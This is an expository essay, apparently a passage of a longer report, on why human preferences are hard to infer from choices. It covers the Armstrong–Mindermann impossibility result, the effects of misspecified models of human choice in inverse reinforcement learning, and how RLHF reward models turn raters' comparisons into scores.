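These results all assume that people choose well given their beliefs, apart from some noise. A study of professional tennis players instead assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and inferred from this that some players had mistaken beliefs about where to serve. We can therefore learn what people want if we assume they choose well, or learn their mistakes if we know what they want, but it is much harder to learn both from the same choices.

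### Three explanations for choosing cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't do it. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. If π is the policy, then

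p(R) = π.

Suppose an AI system already knows a person's policy π perfectly, meaning that it can predict what the person would do in every possible situation. It has nothing more to learn by watching the person, but it still has to work out their reward function R.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

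Here are three explanations of a woman who always chooses cake over fruit.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Choose the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly perverse cake-hater | Choose the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit | Choose cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

A system that accepts the first explanation will bring her cake, one that accepts the second will bring fruit, and one that accepts the third will have no reason to bring either.

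Unlike the problem with the drinks machine, this one remains when we change the environment. If the cafeteria moves the cake to another shelf, the cake-lover will follow it, and so will the cake-hater, who always seeks out what she likes least. The habit specifies an action for every situation, so it too can include finding the cake wherever it is.

Successful prediction does not separate values from mistakes either. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which a model fitted to one group of people accurately predicted how another group would respond to a new policy. This is good evidence for the planner and the reward taken together, but a model with both reversed would have made the same predictions.

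Even ordinary explanations of the same choice can disagree about what a person values. Suppose cake gives 6 units of pleasure now but harms health later, while fruit is worth 0. Anna counts the harm as 4 units and gives it full weight, so cake is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her. Beth counts the harm as 8 units, but when she is standing in front of the cake she gives anything in the future only half its proper weight, so she also values the cake at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2. Both take the cake, though Beth would be better off with fruit by her own values, because at full weight the cake is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her.

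We could tell Anna and Beth apart by asking each to order lunch a week ahead. Everything is then in the future, so Beth values cake at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and orders fruit, while Anna still orders cake. But this works only if we assume that a change between ordering and eating is a sign of temptation. Beth might instead order fruit because she enjoys thinking of herself as someone who does, and then choose what she really wants at lunchtime.

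### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help separate values from mistakes, even though many people's first reaction to the cake-hater is that she is needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

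They start from the fact that any program for a planner and a reward can produce the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few short instructions can also turn a program for the policy into any of the explanations in the table. We get the cake-lover, for instance, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the woman does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then adding a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. All three explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

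A reasonable explanation would also have to specify where she goes wrong, which may take a lot of information. Suppose the program for her behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, the instructions for the cake-lover add 200, and an account of her mistakes adds 50,000. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit, so the system would be practically certain that she never makes mistakes.

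Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that reasonable explanations are this complicated. One reason they give is that an explanation has to specify the size of a bias such as anchoring for each person and product. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about choices like the ones Allais described. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

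One plausible objection is that a person's actual values and biases might be the most compact way to generate their behaviour, just as the rules of chess and a list of a player's weaknesses might be shorter than a list of all the player's moves. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the ones in the table.

Even so, simplicity wouldn't settle the matter, because of another result that doesn't depend on this conjecture. We can turn any explanation into its opposite by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The behaviour is identical, and the change takes very little code. So if we found the right account of the woman's values, an account with exactly the opposite values would be about as simple. A system that considered the two equally likely would calculate an expected reward of zero for every outcome. One account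 might be a few bits shorter in a particular programming language, but that difference would come from the language and wouldn't be evidence about her values.

### Half-maximal regret

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how little a system can guarantee by playing safe when it doesn't know the reward function. A policy's regret is how much reward it gives up compared with the best policy, which is the same idea as the utility loss in the prenatal study. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

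Suppose the system has to serve either cake or fruit, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to serve something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If the system always serves cake, its regret is 2 for someone who hates cake and loves fruit. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 for that person and for someone with the opposite tastes. No policy can have a worst-case expected regret below 1, which is half the maximum regret.

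This is the worst case. A system that makes no assumptions about how people plan can't rule it out, however much behaviour it has observed, but that doesn't mean a system that learns from people will usually do this badly.

### Adding the missing assumptions by hand

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to build in "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because no one can derive these from observation alone. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they like over what they hate would rule out the possibility that someone who chooses cake hates it.

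In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for doing this in detail. He proposed starting from "partial preferences", which are comparisons people make in their minds between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor" or "this would be worse if anyone saw". A procedure would collect these comparisons and combine them into one utility function, using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, to adjust the weight of each comparison.

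The procedure would try to remove errors caused by false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the utility function would include happiness and respect. A system using that function would steer him away from the relationship if he was wrong about its effects.

Applying the agenda to the cake example would mean looking for thoughts such as "I wish I had taken the fruit". These would help to tell Anna from Beth, which their choices at the counter can't do. But somebody still has to decide whether regret after lunch counts for more than desire before it. Armstrong's examples include a person who wants a simple moral system and also wants to preserve the complexity of their values. Weighing those wishes differently would give different utility functions, and there is no independent record of the person's real preferences to check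 them against.

The theorem therefore still applies to the agenda, and Armstrong didn't intend to avoid it. The agenda moves the problem from the data to explicit assumptions that people can examine and dispute. He also wanted a result that would avoid disasters under many versions of the procedure, which would make the exact assumptions less important. He estimated a little over a 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI.

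### Relying on shared human psychology

People seem to separate values from mistakes every day. If a chess beginner loses his queen, the other players conclude that he made a mistake, not that he wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements. They argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn purely from observing behaviour.

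An AI system could start from those shared assumptions. They work well against the most extreme alternatives, since practically everyone would reject the perverse cake-hater explanation, but they help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. One observer may see Beth's choice of cake as a lapse of self-control and another as a sensible pleasure, so developers would have to decide whose judgement to build in.

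Some researchers hope to derive the planner from evolution or from the limits of the brain. In their view, many apparent biases are efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power, and worked well in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that deriving the planner this way would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about their own goals just because evolution favours having more children.

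### Using data other than choices

Asking the woman whether she likes cake doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she hated cake but always acted against her own preferences, she would still say that she loves it, so that answer fits both the ordinary explanation and the reversed one. To learn from what she says, we have to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

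That mild assumption removes much of the ambiguity, but not the errors that affect people's answers, such as loss aversion and anchoring. We turned to choices because answers are unreliable, but we need answers to interpret the choices. We can still use each kind of data to correct the other if their errors have different causes. For example, Beth's statement that she wants to eat less cake doesn't depend on what is next to the till, and her daily purchases don't depend on how someone worded a question.

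Brain scans and response times would add information that choices lack, but they need interpretation too. A scan might show strong activity in an area associated with reward when the woman sees cake. We would still have to work out whether that activity reflects a value or a craving she would rather not have.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't plan perfectly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, which avoids modelling their mistakes in detail. They keep every reward function consistent with all the limits, and call this the feasible reward set. Each extra person can shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

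In the cake and fruit example, suppose that the two rewards can't be negative and add up to 1. If we assume that the woman gives up at most 0.1 in reward by choosing cake, then the reward for fruit can't exceed 0.55. This rules out her valuing only fruit, but it doesn't rule out rewards of 0.5 for both, which would make every choice equally good. To avoid uninformative answers like this, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that gives people's actual behaviour the largest advantage over a policy already known or assumed to be much worse.

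The researchers tested the method in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals between places. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best routes fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, so zero was ideal. The average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a standard method based on the noisy-choice model, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method gives higher rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored most of the portals.

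A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five artificial demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. With the new method, the trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The standard method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

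So a system can learn to do better than any of the people it observes, provided their mistakes differ. In the grid, at least one demonstrator knew about each portal. If all 20 had missed the same one, the data would have contained no example of its use. Many human biases are more like a portal that everyone missed, because most people share them.

The method also depends on setting the right limits. If fruit is worth 0.8 to the woman and cake 0.2, choosing cake leaves her 0.6 worse off, so a limit of 0.1 excludes her true values. A limit of 1 is too loose to exclude anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the right limit, and suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking how well the system performs. They could do that in the grid because they knew the best routes. A developer doing the same for the woman's lunch would already need to know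 how much better off she would be with the fruit.

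## What a wrong model of human choice does to the inferred utility

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, so anyone who infers utilities from choices has to assume some model of the mistakes people make. No such model will match people exactly, a problem researchers call misspecification. Depending on the mismatch, the inferred utilities may be unharmed or even reversed.

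### A doughnut shop on the way to the salad bar

Suppose a woman walks to lunch along a street with a doughnut shop and, three steps further on, a salad bar. A doughnut gives her 10 units of pleasure at once but takes away 8 units ten steps later, when she feels ill. A salad gives her 4 at once and another 6 ten steps later. In total, the salad is worth 10 to her and the doughnut only 2.

Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation, divides each reward by 1 plus the delay before it arrives:

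value = reward / (1 + delay).

Most of the loss in value comes in the first few steps of delay, so a pleasure available now counts for far more than one available slightly later.

| | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the shop | 10/11 − 8/21 = 0.528 | 4/14 + 6/24 = 0.536 |
| At the shop door | 10/1 − 8/11 = 9.27 | 4/4 + 6/14 = 1.43 |

Ten steps away, she narrowly prefers the salad and sets out for it. At the door she strongly prefers the doughnut, and buys one.

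An analyst who uses the noisy-choice model without this kind of discounting will conclude that she values doughnuts more. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds on whether the doughnut or the salad is better by 1. Under the model, she is e (about 2.7) times as likely to buy a doughnut if doughnuts are better than if salads are. After she buys doughnuts at ten lunches, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer.

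*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that allows for temptation and estimates a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. It distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in, from sophisticated people, who do. The woman above is naive, but a sophisticated woman with the same tastes might avoid the shop. Twenty steps from the shop, she values the doughnut at 0.22 and a salad reached by a route four steps longer at 0.30, so she prefers the detour. An analyst who ignores temptation would read the detour as a mistake or a liking for walking.

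In one test, the program was given three trips by a simulated person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at a vegetarian café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Lowering the prior probability of large random errors raised the program's figure above 0.59.

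Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain trips like these, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation when the walker stopped for a doughnut on the way there, and to explanations that involved avoiding temptation when the walker took the long way round. So the program's inferences about a simple case are much like people's. Because the walker was fictional, the experiment couldn't test whether the program or the participants were right about anyone's values.

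### Good predictions from the wrong utilities

A bad model of a person can often predict her actions well enough that an analyst doesn't notice the flaw. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that correctly identifies her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she plans would bring it below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts best could then mean inferring the wrong utilities.

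They also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward that the analyst has to infer. Because the reward shrinks slightly each day she waits, a rational person would do the task on the first day or never.

After Alice had waited six days, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it took. When she did finish, the model attributed the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

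### Worse than ignoring the data

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much error a wrong model of human choice causes in the inferred reward. Nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it, so they programmed simulated people with known rewards and one bias each, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. In the simplest test, the simulated people moved around 20 random environments with ten states each, and a learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions they had.

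The learner's score was its log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the data and treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. In the doughnut example, staying at even odds gives a loss of 0.69, while updating on ten lunches raises it to about 10.

When the person had a systematic bias, a simulated learner that assumed noisy rationality could also have a loss so high that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

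Chan and colleagues were more surprised to find that, when the learner had the correct model, biased behaviour could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. This happened for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on prospect theory. They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where they varied how many steps ahead the driver planned.

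| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The most far-sighted driver merged between two other cars no matter how much they cared about speed, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about their reward function. The learner gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as if it had guessed among the four candidates. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

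This is the same effect as in the noisy-choice model, where someone who always picks A doesn't show how much better A is. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But a learner benefits from a mistake only if it models that mistake precisely.

### How close does the model have to be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses proofs and experiments to test whether small errors in the model of human choice always lead to small errors in the inferred reward. If they did, developers could improve the model gradually and expect the inferred reward to improve with it.

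They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which compares the real probabilities of a person's actions with the ones the model predicts. Suppose a woman values A more than B by 1, so the noisy-choice model predicts that she will pick A 73% of the time. She actually picks it 80% of the time, because A is always closer to hand. Then

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.73) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.27) ≈ 0.013.

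An analyst who trusts the model will infer a utility gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, so the error is 0.39.

A small gap between the assumed model and a person's actual behaviour doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions lie on a continuous scale, for any set of observed actions there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1, the number the analyst happens to observe, so the analyst infers that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that a bias would fall exactly where the data are.

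They also prove a more hopeful result. If θ is the unknown number in the reward function, then under certain conditions

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D.

Here c measures how quickly the observed choices become implausible as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. For the woman choosing between A and B, c is about 0.12, so the formula allows an error in θ of up to about 0.45. If she picked A 99% of the time, c would be about 0.01, and the same D would allow an error of up to 1.6. Even a nearly correct model can therefore make a large error in θ when a person's choices barely respond to the reward.

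The main condition is that, as a reward keeps rising, people never return to an option they had moved away from. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch back to vanilla. This is usually plausible, but Hong and colleagues give an exception in which moving up in a small grid is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

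Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to use. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × A × R × |δ₁ − δ₂| / ((1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)),

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards up to 1, and a true factor of 0.91 mistaken for 0.9, the limit is about 11. A model that simply guessed among the five actions at random would have a D of at most ln 5, or 1.6.

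The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues gave simulated people in grid worlds a false belief about how often they would slip, or made them short-sighted, and small values of D went with small errors in the inferred reward. They then had ten real people play a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before reaching pads off to one side.

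The researchers built a model of the players' behaviour and mixed it in growing proportions into a model of near-perfect play. The more they mixed in, the more accurately they could infer where the pad was. The test was easy, however, because the improved models contained the players' own behaviour and the pad's position was the only unknown.

### Options the person never had

Jeon and colleagues' version of the noisy-choice model requires a list of what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that list is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

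Simulated people demonstrated routes through grids containing lava, with six random pairs of lists for each kind of error in each of four grids. Regret is the reward a robot loses by using its own list instead of the person's real one, so negative regret means the robot earned more reward with the wrong list.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Error in the robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
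| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. Adding options can even help if the person chose the best one anyway, because the robot correctly infers that the chosen option beats the others.

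In the last row, the worst case had a regret of 24.7. Suppose a cafeteria has only crisps and cake left, and a man takes the crisps because they seem less unhealthy. If a robot's list of his options contains crisps, fruit and salad, it will infer that he wants unhealthy food, because crisps are the unhealthiest item on the list. Adding the cake would provide some evidence that he wants healthier food. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers err towards longer lists.

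Random lists may understate the problem, because real people overlook options for systematic reasons. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava altogether. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for the errors in the fourth row.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Developers could also try to learn a person's biases along with their rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Such data help only if the person makes the same kinds of mistake in every task.

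According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning people's biases this way is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues say the method improved very little on assuming noisy rationality. Shah's team attributed the small improvement to their neural network, which was less dependable than exact planning.

The impossibility theorem implies that we need prior knowledge. If we know that the woman from the doughnut example wants to win at chess, her blunders show how far ahead she looks. But to apply this to her lunches, we have to assume that she plans lunch the way she plans her chess moves.

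### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of this work treats a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still discovering her own preferences, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

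Suppose only that a person learns well enough for her average loss from poor choices to shrink towards zero. An observer can then simply treat her most recent choice as her favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rule's total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on her own total loss. But they also prove that no method can reliably recover how much she likes everything else. If she ends up watching only thrillers, for example, the observer can't reliably tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or far less.

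The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing with some randomness. If she follows the noisy-choice model and her estimates of her own enjoyment gradually approach the truth, the observer can infer the differences in reward from how often she chooses each genre. To do this, the observer must know how reliably she chooses. Her early experiments distort the frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows.

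These results assume that she has fixed tastes to discover. If watching thrillers makes her like them more, she and the observer are both trying to learn tastes that change as she watches.

### Looking only a few seconds ahead

Standard IRL methods also assume that people take all future rewards into account. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method uses several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different lengths of time, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead on the highway. The mix of planners changes with the situation.

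The method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions on the road and 71.8% on the highway in episodes kept out of the training data, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. The reward it inferred was nevertheless consistent with the standard method's. The unrealistic assumption about foresight seems to have hurt the predictions more than the inferred values, although there is no independent record of what the participants wanted that could confirm this.

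### Why the theorems are more pessimistic than the experiments

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much bleaker conclusion than Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues compare the values of two reward functions directly. On that measure, a reward function and its exact opposite count as almost the same if all their values are close to zero. Skalse and Abate's measure compares how two reward functions rank every possible policy. It runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 1, when they are opposite.

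Assuming the wrong value of β, the coefficient for how reliably a person picks the better option, does no harm on this measure. If the true β is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every inferred utility gap is twice as large as it should be, but the ranking of the options stays the same.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard IRL model can guarantee an error below 0.5. They prove the same for errors in the assumed probabilities of each action's results.

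The drinks machine shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman gets a reward of 1 from tea and 0 from coffee, and doesn't care which button she presses. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9. One reward function that fits her choices gives −900 for pressing the coffee button and 1,000 for having the coffee, because

−900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0.

If her discount factor is really 0.91, the same reward function makes coffee worth −900 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 10, compared with about 0.9 for tea. A system that plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor will bring her coffee.

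No sensible analyst would choose those rewards, and the experiments didn't allow anything like them. Chan and colleagues' random environments had rewards in only three of the ten states, and Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number to infer. If the analyst at the drinks machine sets the reward for pressing either button to zero, mistaking 0.91 for 0.9 changes the inferred reward for tea by only about 1%. The theorem covers every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem.

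Their measure also does not account for how much utility a mistake would lose. If the woman prefers tea by only 0.01, she will choose it about 50.2% of the time, so a tiny error in her recorded choices could reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts that reversal as the largest possible error, even though bringing her the wrong drink would lower her utility by only 0.01.

An error in β is mild, at least until someone compares the inferred utilities with another person's. Misjudging the strength of a known bias is often mild too, if the analyst has already narrowed down the possible rewards correctly. Omitting a strong bias is a severe error, because each new observation makes the analyst more confident of the wrong answer. It is also a severe error to assume that a person rejected good options they never had and overlook the bad options they did reject.

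## How comparisons of AI answers become a reward score

Most experiments on wrong models of human choice use simulated people or small games, but AI companies rely on the noisy-choice model to train chatbots. In RLHF, a person sees two answers and picks the better one, and a reward model learns from many such picks how to score answers. This is probably the most widely used form of heuristic elicitation. It is quick, but it measures utility correctly only if how often picks disagree reflects how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

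### From two answers to one number

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no single correct poem, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask people which one they prefer.

The developer starts by sampling two answers to the same request, usually from the chatbot it wants to improve. Raters can only compare the answers they are shown, so if the request is for a poem and both answers rhyme, the developer can't tell from their choice whether they would have liked a poem that didn't.

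The rater also gets an instruction about what "better" means. For HH-RLHF, a public data set, the AI company Anthropic asked some raters to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the same rater might make opposite choices under the two instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information "hidden context" because it affects the choice but the reward model doesn't receive it.

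The rater then picks an answer. The data set records the pick, but usually not how much better the answer was or why.

The reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and produces a score, r. Training adjusts the network so that the noisy-choice model would make the recorded picks as likely as possible. For each comparison, the network gets a penalty of

−ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))].

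If the two poems score 1.2 and 0.7, the model predicts a 62% chance that a rater will pick the first. The penalty is 0.47 if the rater picks the first and 0.97 if the rater picks the second. Over many comparisons, training raises the scores of answers like those people chose and lowers the scores of answers like those they rejected.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while keeping its behaviour fairly close to where it started. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it usually makes the same assumption about how people choose.

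Lambert objects that the score compresses a judgement with many dimensions into one number. He also points out that the method treats a rater's picks as independent, although people's preferences can shift over a long series of examples.

### What a 75% majority can mean

If 75% of raters pick answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. As with the million single choices between A and B, different populations could produce that majority.

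| Cause | What the raters are like | Share picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | Everyone prefers A by 1.1 but sometimes picks B | 75% |
| Confusion | Half prefer A and always pick it, and half can't tell and guess | 50% + 25% = 75% |
| Divided public | Three quarters strongly prefer A, and one quarter strongly prefer B | 75% |

The reward model learns the same gap of 1.1 in all three cases, but they call for different responses. If the preference is mild, the chatbot can give everyone A. If half the raters are confused, the developer should find out what confused them, because the other half may prefer A by far more than 1.1. If the public is divided, giving everyone A will badly disappoint one user in four, and the chatbot might do better to ask which kind of answer the user wants.

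Often only one person rates a given pair, so the reward model has to estimate the percentages by pooling pairs that look similar. The estimates therefore mix disagreement between people with differences between the pairs.

### When the minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' comparisons, it will mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

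We can put numbers on a case like this. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1.0, with everyone's utility on a common scale. If all of them always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted score favours A by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The average utility favours B, because

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.34.

The reward model has counted heads, when the average depends on how much each person cares.

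This result holds only if raters never pick the answer they like less. If they follow the noisy-choice model, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 52% of the time, while those who prefer B pick B 73% of the time. A then gets about 42% of the votes, and the fitted score favours B by 0.31, which is close to the truth.

Noise doesn't always solve the problem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer option A and 30% strongly prefer option B. If the utility gaps are 1 and 10, noisy raters give A about 51% of the votes, although B is better by 2.3 on average. Raters who strongly prefer B already pick it almost every time, so an even stronger preference would barely raise its vote share.

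### The score depends on the competition

With more than two answers, the reward model also has to combine results from different pairings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the set. Its rank can therefore depend on which other answers the developer compared it with.

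Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of noisy raters.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. It also beats answer 1 in head-to-head comparisons, with 50.2% of the votes. Answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52%. The fitted ranking puts answer 2 first if answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but puts answer 1 first if answer 3 makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same sampling wouldn't change the result.

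Borda count can also favour an answer that few people love. In another of their examples, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, at 1.0 compared with 1.33 for each of the other two. But they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so a chatbot trained on these comparisons will favour them.

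Shirali and colleagues found similar disagreements in 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although none of the three political groups did. The average reward favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in the assumed sampling changed the Borda winner. The example shows that the two rules can disagree about real patterns of opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone would be worse off under either rule, because the researchers inferred the rewards from how often each group gave each answer.

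A voting rule also gives people reasons to vote strategically. A rater who wants answer 1 to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when she likes the other answer less.

### What the sign estimator assumes

Aouad and colleagues show how the standard method weights raters. They assume utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve. Each rater's preferences then count in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks the first answer. A rater who splits 50–50 has a weight of 0.25, and one who picks one side 95% of the time has a weight of about 0.05. Raters with strong preferences therefore have less influence than they would in a true average.

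Their alternative, the sign estimator, changes only the penalty, counting each prediction as right or wrong regardless of the reward model's confidence. The standard penalty also rewards the model for matching the percentage of people who prefer each answer, and a single formula for a mixed population can't match all of these percentages. The model may therefore rank some pairs incorrectly to fit the percentages for others better.

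The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities if individual utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority in any comparison then prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the sign estimator, which follows majorities, gets the order right.

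This assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. In the 60/40 example, the majority's preference is 0.44 above the average and the minority's is 0.66 below it. If raters always pick their favourite, the sign estimator chooses A, as the standard method does.

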